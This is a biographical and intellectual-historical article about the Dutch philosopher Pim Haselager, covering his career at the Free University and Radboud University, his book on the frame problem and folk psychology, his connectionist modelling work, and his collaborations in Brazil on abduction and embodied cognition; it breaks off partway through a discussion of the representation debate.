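# Pim Haselager: from the frame problem to AI ethics at Radboud University

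## Studies, academic posts and present roles

Willem F. G. (Pim) Haselager is a Dutch philosopher and psychologist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and brain research, and on what they mean for society and for how people understand themselves. He is professor of Societal Implications of Artificial Intelligence at Radboud University in Nijmegen and a principal investigator at its Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour. His 1997 book dealt with the frame problem, which is the difficulty of getting a machine to work out what a change affects, and what is relevant, without checking everything it knows. He then wrote about robots and the body's role in thinking, and later about the ethics of AI and of brain-computer interfaces, which turn measured brain activity into commands for a device. He also gives public talks on these subjects throughout the Netherlands.

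### Studies in Amsterdam

In a May 2025 interview with Vox, Radboud's independent magazine (*When it comes to AI, we are a bit like children*), Haselager said there was no such thing as AI to study when he enrolled at university in 1978. He studied both philosophy and psychology instead. His main question then was "Who am I?", which he meant mostly about the species. The Cold War was at its height, and he wanted to know what makes human beings tick. He liked philosophy's big questions but found its answers too conceptual. He loved that psychology was empirical, but thought it could turn into "an experimental factory that forgot the real questions".

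Haselager has given two different accounts of where he studied psychology. In the interview he says he studied philosophy at the University of Amsterdam and psychology at the Free University (Vrije Universiteit) in the same city, and remembers cycling happily between them. His Brazilian CV lists a first degree in psychology from the University of Amsterdam, from 1978 to 1982. It then lists two master's degrees, both begun in 1984 and finished in 1988 or 1989. One was in the history, theories and systems of psychology at the Free University, and the other was in philosophy at the University of Amsterdam, where Cornelis Verhoeven supervised him. The CV is reproduced in Escavador's *Willem Ferdinand Gerardus Haselager*, which Escavador copied in November 2022 from Lattes, Brazil's national database of researchers' CVs, but the newest publication in it is from 2008.

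Both accounts could be right about the Free University. One explanation, though only a guess, is that the cycling took place after 1984, when he was at both universities, and that he left the first degree out of the interview.

The subject of Haselager's psychology master's was relevant to his later work. He studied the history and theory of psychology, which examines the discipline's concepts and assumptions and is close to philosophy of mind, so this degree also involved philosophy.

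In the same decade he wrote his first programs on a Commodore 64, a cheap home computer that stored data on cassette tape, and became interested in neural networks, whose calculations could still be done by hand. For him philosophy, psychology and computer science "were basically one project", and he told Vox that he saw computer modelling as one more way of studying people. You build a model of some ability, compare its behaviour with that of a person or an animal, and learn from the differences what you have not understood.

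His first publications were more practical. In 1988 he and five colleagues, among them G. van der Veer and Y. Waern, published several papers on how to design the user interface of an electronic mail system. They belonged to a working group of COST, a European programme for cooperation between researchers, and their subject was human factors, the study of how people use equipment. One paper describes a prototype Unix mail system for experiments with users, and another is about whether "transparency" matters to people who are learning Unix mail. A 1990 chapter brought the work together under the idea of designing for the "mental model", the user's picture of how the system works. This work was some distance from the philosophy of mind, but it already dealt with what people think a machine is doing, well before his doctorate.

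### Posts in Amsterdam, Nijmegen and St. Louis

From January 1990 to July 1998 Haselager did research in theoretical psychology at the Free University in Amsterdam. In September 1991 he also began to teach in the department of artificial intelligence and cognitive science in Nijmegen, and he held both posts for about seven years. In Nijmegen he taught cognitive science and its philosophy, robotics, and a course on embodied and situated cognition, which treats thinking as something that depends on a body and its surroundings. He also sat on the department's council. His CV lists him as a full-time assistant professor in Nijmegen from 1991 onwards. This is hard to reconcile with his Amsterdam post and with a doctorate he had yet to finish, and he most likely entered the rank and hours he had when he last updated the form.

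The department's name combined two overlapping fields, cognitive science and AI. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists, linguists and neuroscientists, most of whom treat thinking as a kind of information processing. AI gave the field two competing accounts of what that processing is like.

Classical AI applies explicit rules to symbols. A classical program might store the sentence "if it rains, the street gets wet" in a formal code and derive "the street is wet" from it once the fact that it is raining is entered. Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple connected units, the forerunners of today's neural networks. Instead of storing a list of rules, a connectionist model learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between its units, and what it has learned is spread across many of these connections. In the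 early 1990s researchers disagreed sharply about which approach could explain human thought. In a 1994 article, Haselager and R. J. Jorna defended connectionism against the charge that it was only a return to associationism, the old theory that the mind works by linking ideas that occur together.

He wrote his doctoral thesis at the Free University between 1991 and 1995, supervised by Hans van Rappard, and received his doctorate with distinction. *The right frame of mind: Cognitive science, folk psychology and the frame problem* is about whether cognitive science can support folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Sage published the book, *Cognitive science and folk psychology*, in London in 1997. Van Rappard and Haselager continued to write together, on connectionism and the frame problem (1998) and, with A. D. de Groot, on whether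 cognitive science needs representations (2003).

After the doctorate he stayed at the Free University as a postdoctoral researcher until 1998. That year he also spent a research period at Washington University in St. Louis, working on the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. His CV does not list the months or a host. In 1998 he gave a talk titled "Embedding the frame problem?", and at conferences in Tucson and San Diego he spoke on consciousness and on whether cognitive science was moving back towards early behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour without reference to inner states. His interest had shifted from the choice between symbols and networks, which he had been writing about a few years earlier, to how much of the explanation of behaviour should be inside the head.

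The Amsterdam post ended in July 1998, and in August he began research at the Nijmegen Institute for Cognition and Information (NICI), the university's institute for the experimental and computational study of the mind. From then on, his only Dutch posts were in Nijmegen, but he also became a permanent member of the graduate programme in philosophy at São Paulo State University (UNESP) in Marília, Brazil.

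### Students

Haselager's CV lists nine master's theses that he supervised or co-supervised in Nijmegen between 1998 and 2006. Their subjects follow his interests fairly closely. The two from 1998 are about using dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time, to describe thinking. Two from 2000 are about how minds and brains develop. Several from 2003 onward are about robots, usually simulated, that cooperate or evolve.

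Several of these students became researchers. Iris van Rooij wrote a thesis on the dynamics of categorization in 1998. By 2002 she had published an article in *Cognitive Science* with Haselager and R. Bongers that tried to explain how people imagine an action without appealing to internal representations. She is now professor of Computational Cognitive Science at Radboud, and she signed Guest and van Rooij's *Open Letter*, a protest against the uncritical adoption of AI in universities, under that title. Marcel van Gerven, who modelled the hierarchical development of the cerebral cortex in his 2000 thesis, became a professor of AI at the same university. Johan Kwisthout wrote in 2006 on whether language could have evolved without joint attention, the ability of two individuals to attend to the same thing. Radboud's *Summer School Critical AI Literacy* lists him as an organiser and as professor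 of Probabilistic Graphical Models, a family of methods for reasoning under uncertainty.

The three later worked in quite different fields, and none simply took over Haselager's subject. He also kept working with former students. Van Rooij and Jelle van Dijk, another of the master's students of 2000, were among his co-authors on a 2008 article about whether neuroscience can take the body and its surroundings into account. In 2007 Sebo Uithol began a doctorate with him on representations in AI and cognitive neuroscience, funded by the Dutch national research council.

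### The Donders Institute and the chair

Radboud absorbed NICI into the new Donders Institute around 2008, and NICI's part of it became the Donders Centre for Cognition. Haselager's Radboud University staff profile, *Prof. W.F.G. Haselager (Pim)*, lists him as a principal investigator at both the centre and the institute, meaning that he directs a line of research and is responsible for its people and projects. Around 2013 this line was still called Theoretical Cognitive Science, according to TEDxRadboudU's speaker biography, *Pim Haselager*, which also mentions his teaching in São Paulo and at the University of Trento in Italy.

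According to its current description, his research concerns the implications of AI and cognitive neuroscience for society and for human self-understanding, with robotics, brain-computer interfaces and brain stimulation as the main technologies. He wants to combine experiments, computer models and robots with philosophical questions about knowledge, identity, agency and responsibility. In the 1990s and early 2000s he published articles in *Minds and Machines* and *Philosophical Psychology*. The journals he now names on his Radboud University homepage include *Neuroethics*, *Science and Engineering Ethics* and the *American Journal of Bioethics*.

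It is uncertain when Haselager became professor of Societal Implications of AI, as his profile has no date for the chair. Dutch professors normally give a public inaugural lecture at the start of their tenure, and the university often prints it, but no such lecture by Haselager seems to be available. Vox's *Who threatens humanity* (2017), a student-magazine article about one of his talks, calls him "professor Pim Haselager". This doesn't establish that he held the chair by then, because people at Dutch universities often use "professor" in English for assistant and associate professors. Haselager himself did so in the Brazilian CV, where he entered "professor" as his type of appointment and assistant professor as his rank.

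Only full professors hold the Dutch title *hoogleraar*. It appears at the top of the Dutch version of his Radboud University profile, *prof. dr. W.F.G. Haselager (Pim)*. The rector, José Sanders (2026), also used it in *Het ecosysteem van de universiteit*, recalling that the university had invited him "als hoogleraar AI" (as professor of AI) to give the previous year's anniversary lecture, on 15 May 2025. He was therefore appointed between about 2008, when he was still an assistant professor, and the spring of 2025. The 2013 biography mentions no chair, which is weak evidence for the later part of that range.

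Sanders also said the reason for the invitation was that the university wants students in every discipline to learn what AI can do, how it influences them and where it is undesirable. The rector considers this "AI literacy" as important as literacy about sustainability.

### Teaching and public lectures

Haselager teaches in the bachelor's and master's programmes in AI and in cognitive neuroscience. The part of the curriculum closest to his chair is the master's track Societal Impact of AI. It belongs to a specialisation with two other tracks, Technology Design and a dual degree in AI and Digital Society. Radboud University's *Human Centered Intelligent Systems* describes the specialisation as a two-year, full-time programme in English worth 120 European credits.

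In a February 2025 interview, Radboud University's *We can choose not to follow the destructive AI*, he said the track trains AI specialists to become advisers on responsible innovation. They have to judge whether a system works technically, what it is like to use, and whether it complies with the rules. The students remain AI students throughout and finish with a long research project or an internship. Radboud University's *Study programme* includes Ethics for AI among the courses that every AI master's student takes, including those who choose a more technical route.

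Haselager says he lectures outside the university every week, "from the Zuidas to the church". The Zuidas is Amsterdam's business district, and he also mentions law firms and children's libraries. He says he hears much the same mix of fear of missing out and worry about the risks everywhere, and that nearly every organisation has enthusiasts and sceptics. He finds this useful for his own work because it tells him what concerns people.

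Many of his appearances in Nijmegen are for Radboud Reflects, the university's public lecture programme. In September 2025 he spoke for twenty minutes at a science festival, as part of the programme's *Infinite Solutions (and Limitations) of AI* (2025), about why engineers build chatbots for lonely old people rather than robots that change beds. At another event, included in Radboud Reflects' *Theme Artificial Intelligence*, he discussed with the neuroscientist Fleur Zeldenrust and the artist Roel Heremans what happens to mental privacy when technology can access people's brainwaves.

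His most recent known appearance is in a 2026 Dutch-language podcast, Radboud Reflects' *The Pope on AI*, with Heleen Murre-van den Berg, a scholar of religion. They discuss *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which runs to about 42,000 words on AI and human dignity. The Vatican released it on 25 May 2026, according to Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026), so the podcast was recorded after that. His undated staff profile lists him as working five days a week. There is no sign of a farewell lecture, which Dutch professors usually give when they retire. He very probably still holds the chair in late 2026, though nothing public from that autumn confirms it.

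## The frame problem and folk psychology: the doctoral thesis and the 1997 book

Haselager's thesis, and the book based on it, start from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. We say, for example, that Anna took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Many practices seem to depend on such explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* mentions moral, legal, educational and clinical ones. A court, for instance, wants to know what the defendant intended. Haselager asked whether cognitive science would confirm these explanations or show that people have no beliefs and desires at all. He approached the question through the frame problem, a technical problem in AI.

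### The frame problem, narrow and wide

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted machines to reason in formal logic, described the frame problem in 1969. Their kind of program derives what will be true after an action from a list of facts. But it can't derive from logic alone that anything stays the same. If a robot moves a box, the program can derive where the box ends up, but not that a lamp is still on. McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem in an example about a phone call, where they had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

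Such statements multiply quickly. Suppose the program has 1,000 facts and the robot can perform 50 actions. Any action might affect any fact, so the programmer needs almost 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 statements of what stays the same, leaving out only the facts each action changes. Nearly all of these statements are too obvious for a person ever to think of, and every new action can add another 1,000.

Logicians have since found much shorter ways to write this down, such as one general rule that a fact persists unless some action changes it. This solves the problem of recording what stays the same, but it doesn't explain how people recognize what is relevant. If you come home to a wet kitchen floor, you think almost at once of the dishwasher, or remember that the plumber came yesterday. You don't first consider the price of stamps and reject it as irrelevant. You also can't have sorted the useful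 facts from the useless ones beforehand, because almost anything you know could matter in some situation.

The guess about the dishwasher is a non-demonstrative inference, in which the premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Haselager (1997), in *Cognitive science and folk psychology*, took the frame problem to be the problem of modelling this ability. The fullest public account of his reasoning is a Japanese review by Katsuya Takanashi, *Cognitive Science and Folk Psychology*. According to Takanashi, Haselager rejected the narrow reading as psychologically implausible because its supporters gave deduction the central role in intelligence and ignored what people know about particular subjects. His reading makes the problem considerably harder, because a program could do without the 50,000 statements and still be unable to infer why the floor is wet.

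### Fodor with classical AI, Churchland with connectionism

Haselager was interested in what he called the literal interpretation of folk psychology. This is a stronger view than treating folk psychology as a handy way of talking while staying neutral about what is in the head. It holds that a belief has a content that a sentence can express, such as "it will rain", and that a person can take different attitudes to the same content. Anna may believe, hope or fear that it will rain. These states cause behaviour and are separate from one another, so Anna's belief about the rain can make her fetch an umbrella whatever she believes about the bus timetable.

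The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the literal interpretation. He held that to believe something is to be related in a certain way to a representation, an internal state that stands for something and plays a part in thinking or acting. He thought these representations are symbols in a "language of thought". They have parts and a grammar, as sentences do, and the mind processes them using rules that depend only on their form. Classical AI programs work in much the same way, so classical AI gave Fodor a mechanism by which beliefs could be real and cause things.

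Paul and Patricia Churchland took the opposite view, called eliminative materialism, that beliefs and desires as we now conceive of them don't exist. Paul Churchland took his replacement for them from connectionism, in which thinking consists of turning one pattern of activity in a network into another. The representations are "distributed", meaning that many units help represent each thing and each unit helps represent many things, so the belief about the rain has no single location in the network.

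The frame problem looked like a way to decide between Fodor and Churchland. A classical program has to search a large store for the relevant symbols, which takes time. In a network, the input runs through the connections, and whatever the network has learned can affect the result without a search. Fodor would lose the best available account of how beliefs work if classical AI failed on the frame problem for reasons of principle. If networks succeeded, Churchland would have a theory of common sense with no beliefs in it.

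Fodor defended the classical approach to AI because it explained how a mechanical process could be rational at all, but he was among those who doubted that it would ever account for ordinary reasoning. How well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends on everything else one believes, and Fodor saw no good way to build this dependence into a machine while keeping its reasoning rational.

### The argument of the book

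Haselager's reply to this pessimism draws on the work of Paul Thagard, a philosopher who wrote computer models of abduction. Abduction is C. S. Peirce's name for inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, such as the wet floor. Thagard's models were classical, but they relied heavily on association to retrieve ideas linked to the problem. Fodor objected that this isn't rational, because two ideas can be linked in memory without one being evidence for the other.

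Haselager thought this objection conflated how people arrive at their hypotheses, which is a question for psychology, with whether they are justified in believing them, which is a question for philosophy. A model of human thinking has to answer only the psychological question, so if people jump to conclusions by association, the model should too. He made the point especially on behalf of "scruffy" AI researchers, who put together whatever shortcuts made a program work, while the "neats" wanted to derive everything from clean formal principles. Critics had judged the scruffies' work by how people ought to reason, although its task was to describe how people actually reason.

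This seems right, but it may establish less than Haselager needed. People make mistakes, but they are also remarkably good at noticing what matters, and that is a descriptive fact too. A program that never connects the plumber with the puddle is a poor model of a person, whatever one thinks about justification. So the distinction rebuts one argument that scruffy AI must fail, but the scruffies still have to do nearly all the work of making it succeed.

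Haselager then asked whether connectionism did any better. Some researchers had tried to solve the frame problem with better representations, by finding the right inventory of things in the world and encoding it efficiently. Haselager thought this work eventually led to distributed representations. Takanashi reports that Haselager asked how a network in Churchland's version of connectionism generates hypotheses, what it can represent, and how it selects between competing patterns of activity.

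The networks could apply their knowledge quickly, which is why people had offered them as an answer to the frame problem. But Haselager found that what they could represent was far too limited for higher forms of thinking. Nobody had shown that a network could hold a realistically large amount of complexly structured knowledge, such as who told whom that the plumber was coming, and why. Churchland had also promised a deeper understanding of what makes one explanation better than another, and had proposed simplicity as a criterion. Haselager thought this criterion was hardly new and that it was unclear how to measure simplicity.

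He concluded that folk psychology "still has a fair chance of being vindicated by cognitive science".

Haselager's argument mostly removes two arguments against folk psychology rather than supporting it. He showed that the case for giving up on classical AI was weaker than it looked, and so was the case for connectionism. Neither point is evidence that people have beliefs in Fodor's sense. Concluding that folk psychology has a "fair chance" requires some earlier reason to take it seriously. Its success in daily life is an obvious candidate, but the book isn't about that. The two alliances also don't exhaust the possibilities, since a network might turn out to contain belief-like states and a classical program might do without them. It would have been safer to conclude that folk psychology had not yet been refuted.

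### Reviews

Takanashi liked the book's short, clear account of the two camps and thought it fair of Haselager not to treat connectionism as a cure-all. Takanashi also agreed that both sides should now turn to non-demonstrative inference. But Takanashi concluded that the book offers no general prospect for cognitive science or AI, and is more a review of where the field had been heading and where it had got stuck.

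Takanashi's more substantial criticism is that Haselager hardly discusses one use of folk psychology. Philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett had argued that we use it to make sense of other people as rational and to predict what they will do. Takanashi grants that a book about cognitive science may not have to cover this use, but gives an argument for including it. People adjust their behaviour to how others react to them, and those others understand them in terms of beliefs, desires and good reasons. Standards of how one ought to reason may therefore help steer people's behaviour. If so, this is a problem for Haselager's reply to Fodor, which depends on separating the description of reasoning from its standards.

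Haselager's page for the book also lists reviews by T. Clowry (1999) and Seán Ó Nualláin (*Theory & Psychology*, 2000). Radboud University's list of his publications from 1996 to 2021 includes no reply to any of the reviewers. He did pursue the doubt about connectionism.

### Connectionism from 1998 to 2009

Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, examined the most promising connectionist idea, "intrinsic" representations. If you move a pin on a map, for example, its distance from every other pin changes without anyone having to write down the new distances. If mental representations worked this way, many consequences of a change would follow automatically. Distributed representations seemed as if they might work this way. But Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that the existing models, which dealt with small amounts of structured information,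 would still work at a realistic size. They concluded that the frame problem was at least as serious for connectionism as for classical cognitive science. The tone is more pessimistic than in the 1997 book, where the same comparison had left folk psychology with a fair chance.

The "systematicity" in the title comes from Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 attack on connectionism. It means, for example, that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if thinking uses symbols, because both sentences are built from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could be systematic only by implementing a classical symbol system, in which case connectionism would describe the mind's hardware but explain little about thinking itself.

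Eight years later Haselager was working on a counterexample. *Robust Semantic Systematicity and Distributed Representations in a Connectionist Model of Sentence Comprehension* (Frank and Haselager, 2006) describes a toy world with two characters, Bob and Jilly, who play soccer, hide-and-seek or computer games, or play with the dog. Twenty words make 3,558 sentences about them. The network takes in each sentence word by word and has to produce 150 numbers that represent the situation.

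Stefan Frank had developed this way of representing situations earlier, with other colleagues. A separate network learns which situations occur together, and the resulting numbers reflect how probable those combinations are. In the toy world, Bob and Jilly play soccer only outside. No such rule is stored, but one can calculate from the numbers for "Bob plays soccer" that Bob is almost certainly outside. This is quite close to an intrinsic representation in the 1998 paper's sense.

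Frank and Haselager trained the network on 10,000 sentences and left some out on purpose. It never received "Jilly beats Bob", for example, and it never received any sentence in which someone played hide-and-seek outside or with the dog inside. They then tested it on what they had left out. The score depends on how probable the described situation is according to the network's output, compared with how probable it was before the sentence:

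score = (probability after − probability before) / (highest possible probability − probability before)

A perfect reading scores 1, a sentence that changes nothing scores 0, and a misreading scores below 0. Averaged over ten networks with different starting weights, complete sentences of the "Jilly beats Bob" type scored 0.28 and sentences about entirely new situations scored 0.27. Randomly chosen sentences, some of which the network may have seen in training, scored 0.60. The network nearly always moved toward the correct reading in the two new groups. Complete sentences in these groups never got a negative score, although the network misread the game itself in 7.1% of the sentences about new situations.

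The results held up under a wide range of settings, except in the smallest networks. This mattered because Fodor had insisted that a lucky demonstration explains nothing. Frank and Haselager named two further tests: whether a model works on a larger scale, and whether its representations can be used for inference. They cited, as evidence on inference, an earlier model that used the same representations and correctly predicted experimental data on how people understand stories. They admitted that, on scale, the simulations had to be "expanded considerably", and they cited the 1998 paper among the sources of doubt about earlier models.

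Three years later, Frank, Haselager and van Rooij (2009) reported a larger version in *Connectionist semantic systematicity*. They again trained a recurrent network, which feeds its previous state back in with each new word, but the toy world now had three people and 44 basic events. According to Calvillo, Brouwer and Crocker (2016), in *Connectionist Semantic Systematicity in Language Production*, the team sampled 25,000 situations from this world, compressed them into 150 dimensions, and used 40 words that combine into 13,556 sentences. The trained network could handle new sentences, including sentences about situations absent from its training. Frank and colleagues explained this by the structure of the world itself, in which situations are related in regular ways. In their account, the representations preserve those regularities, and the network can use them without symbols.

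Calvillo and colleagues later reversed the model by having a network produce sentences from situations. On new test items, 88.57% of its sentences were exactly right, but they used the same toy world, so the result gives little indication of how the model would perform at a larger scale.

Monner and Reggia (2013) raised a sharper challenge in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*. They suspected that the 2009 model had learned a hidden symbol system, whose symbols are patterns of activity that can't be seen in the wiring. They trained a different network and showed that it worked this way, but they could only guess about the 2009 model, because Frank and colleagues hadn't analysed its internal representations in a way that would settle the question. If the guess is correct, the model is not a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

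The 2009 model changed Haselager's view less than one might expect. His 1998 doubt had always been about size, and a model of a world with 44 events doesn't resolve it. He did change how he used the systematicity argument. In the 1990s he had used it to limit the claims made for connectionism, but by 2009 he was arguing that networks could compete with symbol systems as an account of the mind. By then, his work in Brazil had also led him to doubt representation itself.

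Frank later addressed the question of size without Haselager. *Getting real about systematicity* (2014) lists the 2009 model among many demonstrations confined to miniature, hand-made worlds. Frank then trained a network and a symbolic grammar on 702,412 real English sentences, about 7.6 million words, and tested both on sentences from three novels, some with their words scrambled. The grammar did slightly better, but the two models' predictions were very similar, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher. In related experiments, the network better predicted how long people take to read each word. Frank concluded that systematicity was no longer worth worrying about. However, the network only had to predict the next word, which falls far short of working out what a sentence implies about the world.

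### What language models mean for the doubt

That seemed true in 2014, but large language models are also networks with distributed representations. They too learn mainly by predicting the next word, but from vastly more text. As of 2026, hundreds of millions of people ask them about everyday situations that no one prepared by hand. A language model will readily suggest the dishwasher or the plumber. The 1998 doubt is out of date insofar as it concerns what networks can do with large amounts of structured information.

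Calvillo, Brouwer and Crocker (2021), in *Semantic Systematicity in Connectionist Language Production*, summed up decades of work by saying that neural networks can achieve systematicity, "but not by default". The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations inside the model. Two of the papers it discusses disagree. Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that neural networks fall short of people because they can't solve the binding problem, keeping track of which property belongs to which object. Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that language models already encode symbols and compute with them. Behaviour alone can't settle this disagreement, so researchers have to look inside the models.

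For folk psychology, this matters more than how well the models perform. If Pavlick is right, networks have learned something like Fodor's symbols without anyone building them in, and Churchland can't cite their success as evidence that the mind works without sentences. If there turn out to be no such symbols, Churchland can point to a machine that shows a good deal of common sense but contains nothing much like a belief. Even so, Anna's reason for taking the umbrella might work quite differently from anything in a machine trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

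## Work with philosophers at UNESP Marília on self-organization and the body

In Brazil, Haselager worked with philosophers who doubted that thinking happens mainly inside the head. The philosophy department at UNESP's campus in Marília, in the interior of São Paulo state, offers master's and doctoral training in cognitive science and philosophy of mind. His main co-author there was Maria Eunice Quilici Gonzalez, a philosopher with a doctorate in cognitive science who works on information and self-organization. Mariana Broens, another philosopher in the department, wrote with Haselager and Gonzalez on consciousness, life and personal identity. In an interview with Jorge, *Entrevista com Maria Eunice Quilici Gonzalez e Lauro F. Barbosa da Silveira*, Gonzalez says she has studied C. S. Peirce since the late 1980s in a group with her colleague Silveira.

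The collaboration was under way by 2000, when Haselager gave two joint talks with Gonzalez at a colloquium in João Pessoa and spoke in Marília on "the representational headache of cognitive science". The CV on Escavador also lists a short course on embodied and situated cognition in 2001, but not where he taught it. Between 2001 and 2005 he helped examine seven master's theses and one doctoral thesis in Marília, on subjects from animal cognition to Merleau-Ponty's philosophy of the body. He supervised a master's thesis there on the concept of autonomy, finished in 2005, and took on a second student in 2007.

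The CV has no dates for his permanent post in the graduate programme, and no UNESP record of them seems to be available. A 2002 article with Gonzalez lists only his Nijmegen address, while one from 2005 also lists the Marília programme, so he may have joined between those years. The date he left is unknown. His Nijmegen institute gave him leave for several long stays in Brazil, but he never moved there fully. FAPESP, the state's research foundation, paid for his work there.

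### How a surprise leads to a new idea

In his 1997 book, Haselager examined Thagard's computer models of abduction in light of the frame problem. In Marília he asked where the explanatory hypotheses come from. He and Gonzalez answered first in Portuguese, in *Raciocínio Abdutivo, Criatividade e Auto-organização* (2002), and then in a longer English version, *Creativity* (2005).

They start from Peirce's idea that a belief is a strong habit. Habits create expectations, and a surprise occurs when something goes against them, or when something happens that one had no expectations about, such as an eclipse. In abduction, someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis H were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that H is true. But H already appears in the second step, so this schema can't explain how anyone thought of it.

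For this, Gonzalez and Haselager turned to self-organization, the emergence of order from interactions among parts without a central controller. They took the idea that it has two phases from the philosopher Michel Debrun. In the primary phase, separate elements meet, ideally by chance, and begin to affect one another, but the groupings they form are fragile. In the secondary phase, some groupings become stable through learning and mutual adjustment. The physicist Hermann Haken called such a pattern an order parameter. The parts produce it together, and it then constrains what each part does. When an audience begins to clap in time, the individual claps create a rhythm, and people who were out of step adjust to it.

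On their account, a person's beliefs are a stable pattern of this kind. A surprise disturbs the pattern, and elements that had little to do with each other can combine. If the new combination becomes stable, it is a new belief, and the person now expects what was surprising before. A severe disturbance can force the person's habits to reorganize more radically.

Their example is the Roman architect Vitruvius, who wanted to explain the acoustics of Greek amphitheatres. Suppose he thought of a voice as something that goes from a speaker to a listener, which doesn't account for echoes. He also knew that ripples spread across water and turn back at the edge, but he hadn't connected this with voices. The echo leads him to connect the two, since echoes are to be expected if sound travels as a wave. Once the idea has settled, he has new expectations, for example that a wall in the wrong place will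 throw an actor's voice back.

Self-organization may explain how new hypotheses arise, or it may only redescribe the process. Gonzalez and Haselager thought it removed a mystery raised by Peirce, who had marvelled at how often people guess right, given how many wrong guesses are possible. They argued that a hypothesis grows out of a long history of interaction with the environment, so it is hard to see how it could fail to be relevant.

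This argument would justify superstitions too, since they grow out of the same sort of history, and Peirce himself thought that the guessing instinct goes wrong more often than right. The account also doesn't explain why Vitruvius thought of ripples rather than a ball bouncing off a wall, which would have explained the echo just as well. In physics an order parameter is useful because one can measure it and predict when it will change, but Gonzalez and Haselager didn't name anything measurable in Vitruvius. So they mostly redescribed how a hypothesis arises, though they did make it plausible that nothing in the mind has to search through all the candidates, which was the difficulty behind the frame problem.

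Ada Lovelace objected in the nineteenth century that a computer can do only what its program allows, and Alan Turing answered that machines often surprised him. Gonzalez and Haselager thought that what matters for creativity is whether the machine itself can be surprised. They considered Thagard's program PI and Rodney Brooks's robots. PI had simulated Vitruvius's discovery, but with at most 60 rules or concepts, chosen for this problem, so it had nothing left to notice. It also had no way of deciding when to start looking for an explanation. The robots, by contrast, reacted directly to their surroundings through competing layers of behaviour, with no central store of knowledge. The layers went on competing whatever happened, and the robots had no way to register that something was out of the ordinary.

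Both points are about how the systems worked, and Gonzalez and Haselager deliberately made them without appealing to consciousness. That makes the argument easier to test, but also easier to overcome. Neither objection would apply to a machine that had broad expectations, detected when they failed, and changed its behavior as a result. Gonzalez and Haselager would then have to rely on how surprise feels, which they had set aside.

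### Imagining an action with a rod

Brooks's robots still mattered to Haselager because they acted without a detailed inner model of the world. They were a prime example of embodied embedded cognition, the view that intelligent behaviour depends on body and surroundings as well as on the brain. Anderson's *Embodied cognition* (2003) summed up the wider movement as treating thinking beings first of all as acting beings. Gonzalez held a similar view, inspired by the psychologist James Gibson, that knowledge consists of dispositions to act skilfully in an environment.

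This idea would appeal to someone who had spent years on the frame problem, because you don't need to store and update the position of every object on your desk if you can look. But looking works only for things that are present. The philosopher Andy Clark called the remaining cases "representation-hungry". They include thinking about distant events and about what would happen if one did something. In these cases, a person seems to need to build an inner model and use it to find the answer.

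Haselager took up this challenge with his former student van Rooij and with Raoul Bongers, who worked in developmental psychology in Nijmegen. They described their experiment first in a conference paper, *The Dynamics of Simple Prediction* (2000), and then in a full article, *A non-representational approach to imagined action* (2002). Fourteen people stood in front of a table with a small cylinder on it, each 75 cm beyond their own maximum reach. They held a wooden rod and judged whether they could reach the cylinder with it, without trying to. The rods ranged from 57 to 91.5 cm in steps of 1.5 cm, too small a difference to feel. They were presented in order of increasing and then decreasing length, in the reverse pattern, or at random. Each person made 480 judgements and never learned whether they were right.

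If people simply compared the rod with the distance, the order shouldn't matter. The team expected that it would, and borrowed a model that Betty Tuller and colleagues had developed for how people categorize speech sounds:

V(x) = kx − ½x² + ¼x⁴

Here x is the judgement, and one can picture V as a landscape in which a ball rolls into the nearest valley. One valley is "no" and the other is "yes". The number k tilts the landscape. When k lies between about −0.385 and 0.385 both valleys exist, and the ball tends to stay where it is. Beyond those values one valley disappears and the ball has to roll into the other. The team then made k depend on the rod and on the person's earlier answers:

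k = λ + (N_no − N_yes)S

λ rises with the length of the rod, the two N terms grow with the number of "no" and "yes" answers so far, and S stands for characteristics of the person, such as attention. A long series of "no" answers therefore pushes k up and brings the switch to "yes" forward, while a series of "yes" answers has the opposite effect.

The team excluded two participants who overestimated their reach so much that they never switched in some series. The other twelve switched at an average of 66.9 cm when the rods were getting longer and 70.7 cm when they were getting shorter. So a typical participant would accept a 69 cm rod when the rods were getting longer but reject it when they were getting shorter. Participants switched early in this way in 66 of the paired series, switched late in 20, and switched at the same length in both directions in 6.

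The model also predicted, less obviously, that early switching would be more common when the rods first got longer and then shorter, because people overestimated their reach and so gave more "yes" than "no" answers. Early switching occurred in 37 series with that order and 29 with the reverse order, while holding on too long showed the opposite pattern (6 and 14). The difference was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.035).

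The experiment shows fairly convincingly that the judgement depends on its own recent history, but it is much weaker evidence against representation. The model covers when an answer flips but takes λ as an input, so it doesn't explain how people relate the feel of a rod to a distance across the room. Someone who believes in inner models could add the assumption that people grow less sure of an answer the more often they repeat it, and would get much the same results. The team also never measured S, which leaves the model a good deal of freedom. And the task may not have been very representation-hungry, because participants held the rod and could see the whole table, and had to imagine only the reaching.

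### Whether the dispute over representation has an answer

A year later Haselager himself questioned the terms of the debate. In *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism: a debate for the sake of appearance* (2003), he, A. D. de Groot and Hans van Rappard argued that cognitive science had no workable test for whether a system contains representations, so neither side could show that it was right.

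A standard example in this debate is the governor of a steam engine. Two weighted arms swing outward as the engine speeds up, which closes a valve and slows the engine. Tim van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, and William Bechtel maintained that it does. They agreed on how the governor works, so studying its mechanism further wouldn't settle their disagreement.

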